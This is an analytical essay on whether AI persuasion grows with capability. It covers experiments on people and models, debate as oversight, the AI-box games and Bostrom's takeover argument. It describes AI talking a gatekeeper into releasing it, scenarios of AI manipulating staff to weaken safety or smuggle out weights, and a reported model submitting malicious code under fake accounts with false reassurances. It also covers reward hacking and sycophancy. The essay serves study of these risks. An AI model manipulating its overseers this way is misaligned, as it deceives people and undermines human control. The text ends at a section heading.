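Even at human speed, the AI was as persuasive as champion debaters who had trained against it. *This House Debates AI* found a similar balance in 100 formal debates between an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters gave the model the win 51.2 percent of the time and ranked it sixth out of 21 on average score. But the raters were judging the quality of the debating, not reporting changes in their own opinions.

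The handicap also lowered targets' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points, but they rated it 7.5 points more human. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the handicap mainly cut the information people received. But it also made the AI slower, terser and less pleasant to talk to, so the test cannot show how much each change mattered. Varying the AI's speed and message length separately would help to separate these effects.

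Some of the speed gap came from the software. Human persuaders could not paste in text, which kept them from using AI-written messages but also from using prepared notes. They also could not start typing until the target replied. The researchers acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed people down compared with real text conversations.

### Counting the claims

The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect.

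The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims goes with about the same gain. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so if the missing claims explain all 4.1 points that the slowed AI lost, each doubling adds about 2.5 points. An AI that made 74 claims would then gain only about another 2.5 points, assuming people read every claim.

After adjusting for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over humans. When the analysis left out the slowed AI, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI, with a plausible range from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more. When it included the slowed AI, humans were if anything slightly more persuasive.

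Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, though. Targets could end the conversation after the second turn, so those who were already being persuaded may have stayed longer and seen more claims. Persuaders who make more claims also tend to write more, and Wood, Kallgren and Preisler found that longer messages are more persuasive to people who know little about a subject. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that the pattern is consistent with claim density explaining much of AI's lead.

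Liu and colleagues' analysis of the quiz conversations suggests a different explanation, that models persuade better because they express more conviction than people do. The two explanations may overlap, since someone who backs every point with a figure also sounds sure of it. However, the effect of conviction may wear off faster, since the model in the quiz became less persuasive over repeated interactions while the human persuaders did not.

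Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, most likely because targets could rarely tell them apart. Someone in a 14-minute chat about pensions has little chance to check 37 claims, and an invented statistic can sound as specific and relevant as a real one.

Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest the same thing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. But models became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to use only accurate information. Few true facts support a false theory, so an honest persuader probably runs out of material. If so, accuracy has less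 effect on whether people accept a claim than on how many claims a persuader can make.

### Is speed a form of intelligence?

AI's lead seems to come more from speed and ready knowledge than from insight into the target. The AI lost its lead when slowed to human speed, even though a persuader who understood people better should have made better use of 51 words than a debater could. Coached debaters who had studied what the AI would have said in their place still fell short, perhaps because they could not find and type that much material in the time. Earlier experiments also found that giving a model personal details about the target added less than a point.

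One reply is that commanding facts at speed is itself a kind of intelligence. Most people would call someone brilliant if they could produce 37 relevant facts in 15 minutes without notes. Psychologists count acquired knowledge as crystallised intelligence, and many intelligence tests have time limits, including the 12-minute test taken by the managers in Antonakis and colleagues' study. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarises a Google DeepMind paper on superintelligence that lists faster processing, larger working memory and better memorisation among the advantages of digital minds. On this view, researchers removed part of the AI's intelligence when they slowed it down, and then found that it was no better than a person.

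The reply makes a fair point about the word, and recalling facts that answer a particular objection requires understanding the objection as well as a good memory. But the kind of ability matters for predicting what more capable models could do. A target can read only so much in 14 minutes, so an advantage in volume should level off once the AI writes as much as people are willing to read. There is no such obvious limit on the advantage a persuader could gain by working out what would change a particular person's mind, but these experiments give little sign that AI is better at this than skilled humans.

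The slowed AI is weaker evidence on that last point than it seems. The researchers told every model to persuade by giving information, because that had worked best in their earlier experiments. With only 51 words, a model following those instructions may give nothing but facts when a well-chosen question would persuade better. The test shows that this strategy loses its advantage at human speed, but another strategy might keep more of it.

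### Which models and which targets?

According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, its models Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the strongest persuaders, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The ranking is rough because the models were not all tested in the same experiments. Still, Opus 4.1 outranked GPT-5.4, which came out later, so newer models are not always more persuasive.

Claim density explained about 90 percent of the differences between versions of AI, including the slowed one. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so someone choosing a model for its persuasiveness alone could get either an accurate or a misleading one.

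AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This fits the explanation based on information, because well-informed people have already heard some of the facts and can dispute others. But the difference is modest, since the lead among the better informed was still more than three quarters as large.

These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not directly measure how well knowledge protects people from AI. For example, if AI moved uninformed people by 14 points and informed people by 12, while humans moved them by 7 and 6.6, informed people would be slightly harder for both to persuade, and AI's lead would fall from 7.0 points to 5.4. The lead would fall by the same amount if AI moved both groups by 13 points and humans moved them by 6 and 7.6, but knowledge would then give no protection from AI. The comparison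 also cannot separate the effect of knowing about an issue from that of caring about it.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back to answer the same questions, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Targets from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the earlier persuasion no longer had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

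In the team's 2025 experiments, about two fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the two sets of experiments are comparable, the effect fades mostly in the first weeks and slowly after that. Under Petty and Cacioppo's theory, opinions based on careful thought should last, so perhaps many targets accepted the facts without thinking them through. Everyday news and conversation may also have moved them back towards their old views.

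How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that wins someone over in March has probably lost most of the benefit by a November election, but a swindler needs the target to believe the story only until they hand over the money.

The targets were also unusually easy to reach. They were paid about £12 an hour and had agreed to take part in conversations, which *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls "easy-mode persuasion". *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Human persuaders also benefited from having paid listeners, so the payment gives more reason to doubt the size of AI's effect outside the experiments than its lead within them. In the first two experiments, about 5 percent of targets dropped out before giving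 a final rating, and the rate differed between those talking to AI and those talking to humans. AI stayed ahead even under worst-case assumptions about who had left.

Debating by text probably helped the AI. A debater who sends 51 words every 92 seconds writes 33 words a minute, and people speak several times faster than that. In a spoken conversation, humans could say far more, while an AI would have to slow down enough for a listener to follow. If the AI's lead comes from volume, it should shrink in speech. Hackenburg and colleagues note that speech also differs from text in other ways, such as rapport and the persuader's standing, which could help either side.

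The human persuaders were also all strangers to their targets. Much real persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and their patients, and the researchers caution that AI may not outperform people whom the target already knows and trusts.

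## Language models persuading one another: both intelligences varied at once

Language models can play both persuader and target, so researchers can have each of several models try to persuade all the others. This varies the ability of both parties at once, which is needed to test the capability gap.

The results form a grid with a row for each persuader and a column for each target. The invented figures below show how often the target changes its answer.

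| | Weak target | Middling target | Strong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak persuader | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Middling persuader | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Strong persuader | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The target's ability varies along each row, and the persuader's varies down each column. Here success falls from 60 to 20 percent along every row and stays the same down every column, so only the target's ability matters. But someone who tested only the strong persuader with the weak target (60 percent) and the weak persuader with the strong target (20 percent) would probably conclude that success depends on the gap between the two models' abilities.

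The diagonal from top left to bottom right exposes the mistake. Persuader and target are equally able in all three of those cells, so if only the gap mattered, the three figures would be the same. They are 60, 40 and 20. A simple formula covers both cases:

success = base rate + p × persuader's ability − t × target's ability

If ability runs from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong), the table has a base rate of 60, p = 0 and t = 20. For success to depend only on the gap in ability, p and t must be equal and above zero.

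### Weak targets and padded arguments

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models as persuaders and targets in every combination. Three could either reason at length before answering or answer straight away, making ten versions in all. Each persuader wrote one message defending a wrong answer to a multiple-choice exam question that the target had got right. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on a mathematics test.

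The real results were much like those in the invented grid. Weaker targets switched to the wrong answer more often for almost every model that wrote the message, while weaker persuaders did about as well as stronger ones. The same was true on 1,000 debatable claims, though all the targets were easier to persuade on these. Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusion about persuaders to simple questions.

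Part of the difference between targets may come from lucky guesses. Suppose a weak model can reliably answer 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses on the rest. About 15 of those guesses will be right, so they make up 15 of its 55 correct answers. A strong model that can reliably answer 88 will guess about 3 more correctly, so guesses make up only 3 of its 91 correct answers. Since a model has no grounds for defending a guess, the weak model would give up correct answers more often even if it were just as good at judging arguments.

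Reasoning seems to help targets resist persuasion, separately from knowledge. When the same target model reasoned before answering, persuaders' success rate fell by 3.4 percentage points on average. The reduction was 10.4 points when the persuader's written reasoning accompanied its message.

To find out why that written reasoning was persuasive, the researchers replaced it with other material. They used one small persuader, Hunyuan-7B, and one small target, Qwen2.5-7B.

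| Material added to the message | Target switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Blank filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Reasoning by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4% |

If blank filler works nearly as well as reasoning, a persuader gains little by reasoning better. The last row suggests that ability can even hinder persuasion, since Gemini is the more capable model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. A capable model that thinks through a false answer may well mention the true one. Gemini's success as a persuader also fell by 8.7 points when it reasoned privately before writing its message, and the researchers suspect that conflicting material got into the message.

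### Middle-sized targets in the Qwen family

Models from different developers differ in much more than ability, so Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), compared four sizes of one model, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, ranging from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. They were part of a larger grid of nine small models. Each model played a series of characters, such as a Ghanaian fisherman, and argued about statements taken from propaganda. Roy estimated the target's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to different answers before and after reading the argument, and scored the change in those beliefs, with 0 meaning no change.

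Across all nine models, scores depended far more on the target than on the persuader. Average scores ranged from about 0.12 to 0.15 by persuader and from 0.04 to 0.25 by target.

When Qwen models tried to persuade one another, the 7-billion-parameter target was the easiest to persuade, the smallest was somewhat persuadable, and the largest was hardly persuaded at all. Larger persuaders were at best slightly more effective than smaller ones, and sometimes slightly less. When the persuaders included other developers' models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was still the easiest of the four targets to persuade, but the smallest was now the hardest.

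McGuire's model of reception and yielding can produce this hump, because the least able targets don't take in the argument and the most able take it in but reject it. Roy gives a similar explanation, that the middle-sized model can follow a complex argument but lacks the stable beliefs to resist it. This fits the results but is a guess, because Roy didn't test whether the smallest model had understood the arguments. Size also doesn't predict resistance outside the Qwen family. The most resistant of the nine targets had 8 billion parameters, fewer than the largest Qwen.

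A more serious problem is that the score measures how far beliefs moved but not in which direction, so a target that reacted against an argument would get the same score as one that accepted it. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found such reactions, with arguments from smaller models more strongly reinforcing the target's original opinion, perhaps because a poor justification looked like evidence against the view it supported. Some of the movement in Roy's grid could therefore be away from the persuader's position.

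### More turns, more advantage for the persuader

An able persuader cannot respond to the target if it sends only one message. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) compared one turn of persuasion with three, using 475 debatable claims and a seven-point scale of agreement. The target was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, gained 0.23 points against it in one turn and 1.27 in three. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B acting as persuader gained 0.04 points in one turn and 0.42 in three.

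Size alone doesn't explain the difference. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained 0.44 points over three turns, barely more than the one with 8 billion. A small amount of training in persuasion raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's gain from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of a much larger model. In the political experiments with people, training models to persuade also made up for their small size.

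Cheng and You also varied the target for DeepSeek-R1 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Together, those results form a small grid, with the Llama's scores from before its training.

| Turns | Persuader | Target: Llama 3.1 8B | Target: Mistral 7B | Target: Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.01 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| One | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.48 | 0.71 |
| Three | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.21 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
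| Three | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 | 1.81 | 1.06 |

When the persuader had one turn, replacing the small model with DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times larger, added about 0.2 points on average. Replacing the Llama target with Mistral added more than 1.2 points. Over three turns, the stronger persuader's average advantage tripled to about 0.6 points. Zhao's result for persuaders may therefore depend on giving them only one message.

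The three targets are about the same size, so the large differences between them must come from something else, such as their training. DeepSeek-R1 moved Qwen more than it moved Llama in one turn but less in three, so a target's resistance to one message is evidently a poor guide to its resistance over a conversation.

Larger persuaders also varied their messages more from turn to turn, which could mean they were adapting to the target. But repeating the same point may stop working after a while, in which case variety would help even without adaptation.

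Other experiments with mixed groups of models give less support to the idea that more capable models are generally more persuasive. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* found that larger models were more persuasive overall, but this result came mostly from groups in which every model was the same. In groups that mixed large and small models from one family, small Llama and Gemma models had at least as much influence as large ones, although small Qwen models had little effect on large ones. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear ranking of persuaders, because a model's success varied considerably with its target and the setting.

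### Judges that hear both sides

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 versions of language models as judges in 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which the real judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was plainly wrong. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments for each side, and the researchers assigned these models to sides at random.

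A judge that ignored the arguments would therefore let each advocate win about half the time. Every judge favoured the better advocates to some extent, and in the most uneven pairing the stronger one won between 63 and 91 percent of cases, depending on the judge. The persuader clearly mattered, even though each side sent only one message. The questions were much harder than Zhao's, which leaves more room for one advocate to argue better than another.

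Some of the smallest models seemed hard to persuade, but they may have been picking winners at random, which would also give each advocate about half the wins. To check, Suttle and Lillis gave each judge only one argument, against the verdict it had reached on its own. They also swapped the order of the two sides. The table shows results for three of the judges.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most uneven pairing | Changed verdict after one opposing argument | Changed verdict when the order was swapped |
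|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 58% |

GPT-5-nano was the judge least affected by the quality of the advocates, apparently because it couldn't distinguish the better argument from the worse one. It was one of the easiest judges to persuade when only one advocate argued, and its verdict changed more than half the time when the two sides swapped places. GPT-5.1 was much steadier on both tests, which suggests that it relied on its own assessment of the case.

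A target's ability can therefore have opposite effects. It protects against a lone persuader, but a target also needs that ability to recognise the better of two arguments. A manipulator facing a weak judge would do best to prevent the judge from hearing the other side.

Ability did not protect every strong model from persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning at length, changed its verdict in 11 percent of trials after reading one opposing argument. It did so in 55 percent when the same argument came as a user's reply to the verdict it had just given. The model's ability was the same both times, so the difference must come from how the argument was presented. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful.

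### Debate before a weaker judge

AI safety researchers are interested in such judges because people may one day have to evaluate answers from systems more capable than they are. One proposal is to have two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tried this with questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Both human and AI judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

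Khan's judges lacked information, which is different from lacking ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that such experiments should also cover gaps in reasoning and other skills. It kept the debater the same, varied the judge, and found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker models correct theirs.

Other recent experiments have found that weaker AI judges benefit from debate, sometimes more than strong ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used programming problems, debate clearly outperformed one-sided advice when the judge was smaller than the debaters. When the judge was the same size as the debaters, debate's advantage was about a quarter as large, because the larger judge was better at assessing the answers by itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking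 in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first debater an extra turn to answer its critic. With that turn, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a normal judge without it.

Differences in how weak the judges are could explain the disagreement. A judge gains most from a debate when it can follow the arguments but couldn't solve the problem alone, and gains nothing if it can't follow them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers some support. Its weakest judges did 6.3 percent better when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3 percent better with the debate. These figures come from only one pair of advisers, so the pattern may not be general.

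An opponent also makes some crude tricks less useful. In the experiment with the extra turn, a model trained without a critic learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced" into its answers. It had become better at winning approval but not at the task. When two debaters are equally able, neither necessarily controls the verdict, even if both are far more able than the judge.

### Do model targets behave like people?

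Cheng and You had 45 people read 149 of the conversations to check their setup. The reviewers generally thought the target's changes of opinion were reasonable in direction and size. This is weak evidence that people would have responded the same way, because a person can find a reaction reasonable without sharing it. The check also covered only one target, the Llama model that was hardest to move in a single turn.

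A stricter test is whether the same persuaders do best against different kinds of target. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models and one deliberately bad persuader against three simulated people. The bad persuader repeated one sentence every turn, saying that the claim was true or that it was false. Two of the targets were language models, one with a list of related beliefs in its instructions. The third kept its beliefs in a separate network of probabilities and updated them as each argument arrived.

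Bare repetition ranked second of six persuaders against the plain language model, first against the language model that had the list, and last against the probability network. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the plain model's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one point. Zhao's targets were also susceptible to repeated conclusions.

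The probability network is also only a simulation of a person. Moore and colleagues report that its conversations scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real people and about 64 for the two language models, but the scorer was another language model. The network's changes of belief matched those of actual participants only slightly better than the language models' did (an average error of 0.143, against 0.145 for both language models). The researchers didn't try the repeated sentence on people. Their results show that the choice of simulation can reverse a ranking, but are much weaker evidence about which ranking is right.

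Experiments that included people give further reasons for caution about applying these results to people. OpenAI's o3 was better than human persuaders at persuading people, but worse at persuading the "rational bot". People and weaker models also responded differently to debate. The effect of conversation seems more likely to carry over, since conversations also persuaded people more than single messages did.

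The finding that a persuader's ability hardly matters is probably the least safe to apply to people. If a target responds to filler and repetition, a better argument has little chance to stand out, which would hide differences between persuaders. In the political experiments on people, larger models persuaded better than small ones, at least up to the point where their messages became coherent. The finding about targets is hard to apply to people for a different reason. A small language model that abandons a correct answer after reading blank filler is failing in a way that few people would, whatever their intelligence, so its gullibility is weak evidence of whether a person with an IQ of 90 is easier to persuade than one with an IQ of 120.

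## The AI-box games and the claim that a much smarter mind could control beliefs

No experiment has tested a persuader far more intelligent than people in every respect. The claim that such a persuader could make people believe almost anything depends on analogies, theory and a few role-playing games.

The games grew out of a proposal to keep advanced AI safe by running it on a sealed computer (the "box") whose only link to the outside world was a text channel to a human gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, replied that an AI much more intelligent than people would talk the gatekeeper into letting it out. When people told him that no words could make them do that, he offered to play the AI himself.

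### Five games in a private chat

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell, promising him $10 if he kept the AI in the box. In July he played David McFadzean for $20. Both men let the AI out. The players had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules, which he said he had already followed in the first two games.

Under these rules, the gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full time but can resist in any way, including by being illogical, dropping out of character or repeating "no". The person playing the AI can lie and decide what happens inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can announce that the AI has supplied one. The player cannot offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily, so being tricked into typing the wrong words doesn't count. Afterwards, neither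 side reveals more than the result unless both agree.

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. His only later hint about his method was that he had used no clever trick and had done it "the hard way".

Yudkowsky won three of five games, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. He won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes games, which might mean that people resist harder when more money is at stake. But if the stakes made no difference, three wins in five games would still include both low-stakes games 30 percent of the time.

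The wins are hard to interpret because the conversations were kept secret. A gatekeeper may have released the AI to make other people take the danger more seriously, a reason that applies only in a game. Yudkowsky himself described the results as anecdotal.

The wins are evidence against the claim that nothing anyone could type would change a determined gatekeeper's decision, at least when only $10 or $20 is at stake. They provide very little evidence about the effect of intelligence. The same person played the AI every time, and both players were human, so the games didn't vary the persuader's ability or the gap in intelligence between the players. People who believe in the danger argue that if a person can sometimes win, a far more intelligent AI should win more often. That is plausible, but it assumes that the person playing the AI won because of intelligence.

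### From a capability gap to control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea part of a larger argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed several "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, they include social manipulation, strategic planning and the ability to improve its own intelligence. The part of his argument about persuasion runs roughly as follows.

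1. People can build an AI system far more intelligent than any human.
2. Such a system will have great social skill, or will be able to acquire it.
3. With a large enough advantage in social skill, a persuader can get a chosen person to believe or do almost anything.
4. People will have to communicate with the system in order to use it.
5. The system can therefore get the people who guard it to give up control.

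The reading group's summary offers some support for the second premise, since an AI that is very good at AI research might use that skill to give itself social skills. The third premise is the doubtful one, because even if more capable models persuade somewhat better, it doesn't follow that a large enough advantage makes a persuader irresistible. In the political experiments, each further gain took about ten times as much computing power as the last.

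In Bostrom's wider argument, an AI could gain control of humans without relying on persuasion alone. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, describes the AI as having "cognitive and physical means" of bringing humans under its control. An AI that could build weapons or make money would not have to persuade everyone.

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted instead that AI would surpass people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, Tadepalli reports. If so, the danger would not depend on a wide gap in general intelligence. A system could be about as intelligent as its targets overall and still be far better than any person at persuading them, much as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without being good at anything else.

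### A genius and a cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the third premise in a talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat and work out ways to persuade it, but if the cat didn't want to go in, his much greater intelligence would not help. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI on a server would also have no body and would have to get its way by talking. He added that even the able-bodied Einstein would have to move a cat by force, not intelligence.

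Cegłowski also doubts that a much greater mind could think like a human, any more than people can think like cats. Simonton's theory of leadership similarly predicts that someone far more intelligent than an audience loses influence over it.

*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that has supported Yudkowsky's work, answers that a patient person could train the cat with rewards. Its more important reply is that people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, which makes them easier to persuade, hire or blackmail through a text channel.

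The reply is a good answer to the analogy. A cat resists arguments because it can't understand them (a failure of reception, in McGuire's terms), but human gatekeepers can. Language models have also learned from vast amounts of human writing, while people have nothing comparable from cats, so we have less reason to expect an advanced AI to be unable to model human thinking. But showing that words can move people doesn't show that the right words could move anyone to do anything. And hiring and blackmail work by changing what a person stands to gain or lose, so they don't show that an AI could control beliefs.

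### Are people hard to move?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raises a more serious objection. He argues that people are not gullible, because humans who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit. In his view, people evolved to check what they hear against their existing beliefs and the speaker's motives, and most attempts at mass persuasion fail. The army's films fit this view well, since they taught soldiers a great deal but barely changed their willingness to fight.

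Some people who worry about AI persuasion accept part of the argument. *Risks from AI persuasion* concedes that, for evolutionary reasons, brief contact with untrusted parties should not easily change people's behavior in important ways. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that evolution may already have made humans good at persuasion, because persuading others has long helped people have children, and that this may leave AI less room to do better.

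*Risks from AI persuasion* replies that the limit on persuasion today is the time persuaders can spend with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and they have years to do it. An AI companion that someone talks to every evening could have similar influence without being better at persuasion than a human. The companion would not have to overcome the person's vigilance, because it would no longer be an untrusted stranger.

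People may also be less vigilant towards AI than towards other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

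The reason seems to be that people saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many thought its opinions were fixed in its code. Petty and Cacioppo's theory would predict the result, since people who don't produce counterarguments have less protection against persuasion. Still, few people have strong feelings about when to exercise, and Mercier's argument is mainly about beliefs that matter to the people who hold them.

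### Persuasion without magic arguments

The cat and the vigilant human are both replies to the idea of a persuader nobody could resist. Linch (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that the danger doesn't require such a persuader. Linch calls persuasion superhuman if it is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects, and gives the examples of an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Such an AI would not need arguments that work like magic or "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack a person's thinking as a hacker hijacks a program.

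This makes the claim more plausible, because people have won enormous influence by ordinary means, but it also makes the claim weaker. Clinton lost some elections, and most voters who heard him did not change sides. An AI somewhat better than the best politicians could win power over institutions without controlling the beliefs of any particular opponent.

Linch counts many kinds of influence as persuasion, including some that don't change what a person believes about the question at hand. For example, a general loyal to the government may join a coup once convinced that all the other generals will. If every general believes this, they may all join, so a persuader who controls what each general hears about the others could cause a coup that none of them wanted.

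*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also emphasises the target's surroundings. An AI in wide use could influence a person's allies and social media as well as the person, who might be unable to avoid it. According to the post, the truth would probably not win out, because people have a poor record of changing their minds when trusted people around them all believe the same thing. This argument applies only to AI systems that already have a large role in how people get information, which a boxed AI with one gatekeeper does not have.

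Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, turn from one gatekeeper to the many people whose decisions keep AI under control. They describe five scenarios at AI companies:

- A chief executive relaxes safety standards.
- A research director drops a promising safety programme.
- An engineer accepts vulnerable code.
- A security engineer helps to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.
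- A security analyst suppresses important alerts.

The authors split the risk into parts that researchers could estimate separately. For persuasion to cause a bad decision, somebody has to discuss the decision with an AI, the AI has to try to persuade them, and the attempt has to work. With invented figures, suppose that a company makes 1,000 such decisions a year and staff discuss 80 percent of them with an AI. If the AI tries to mislead them 1 percent of the time and succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, the expected number of bad decisions is:

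1,000 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.4 a year

Doubling either the success rate or how often the AI tries would double the result. An AI that is only modestly persuasive can therefore do serious damage if it tries often enough. But Levy and colleagues point out that a failed attempt can make the human overseer more suspicious.

Eight researchers assessed the five scenarios. Their median rating was "realistic" or "very realistic" for four of them, but they disagreed about which was riskiest, and almost every scenario received every rank from at least one of them. Those who gave low estimates thought mostly about obstacles, such as software that monitors AI for manipulation, while those who gave high estimates tended to assume that the AI had got past the obstacles. Eight people's opinions are weak evidence about how large the risk is, but their disagreement shows what researchers would need to measure.

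According to Levy and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has already made one real attempt at manipulation, when it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during the AISI cyber security test. It submitted the code under a false identity with a harmless-sounding explanation, and endorsed it from a second fake account. It also emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval and gave false reassurances to a user who asked questions. Vigilant people stopped it, as Mercier might have predicted. But they had to be vigilant every time, and the attempt took the AI very little effort.

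### How far can evidence move a rational target?

Economists have worked out how much a persuader can achieve against a perfectly rational target. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without further evidence and convict 30 percent with perfect evidence.

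The prosecutor can do better by choosing what to investigate. The law requires him to report the full result of the investigation, but he decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three sevenths of innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, it gives these results:

| | Investigation points to guilt | Investigation points to innocence |
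|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is guilty in 30 cases out of 60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The prosecutor can't do better than 60 percent, because a rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief they held before. Here the judge ends up 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 percent of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40 percent, which averages to the original 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). If some evidence would make a rational person more confident, its absence must make them less confident. Otherwise they could predict becoming more confident,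 and should be more confident already.

A general limit follows. Suppose the target acts only on reaching a certain level of belief, the threshold. The cases in which the target reaches it contribute at least their frequency times the threshold to the average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore:

highest possible chance of success = belief beforehand ÷ threshold

| Belief beforehand | Threshold for acting | Highest possible chance of success |
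|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% |

A gatekeeper who starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that releasing the AI is safe, and who would release it at 50 percent, will release it at most 2 percent of the time. In half of those cases, release would be safe. The limit holds for any number of conversations, because the gatekeeper's final belief must still average 1 percent.

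Neither party's intelligence appears in the formula. A persuader needs skill to design the investigation that reaches the limit, but further intelligence cannot raise that limit. The third premise of the argument for control is false when the target is rational and meets the model's assumptions.

The limit protects sceptics much better than it protects people who are already half convinced. Someone who thinks a claim is 40 percent likely to be true, and would act on it at 50 percent, might be persuaded to act 80 percent of the time. People who consult an AI every day, and have good reason to trust it, would often start out half convinced of what it tells them.

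### What breaks the limit

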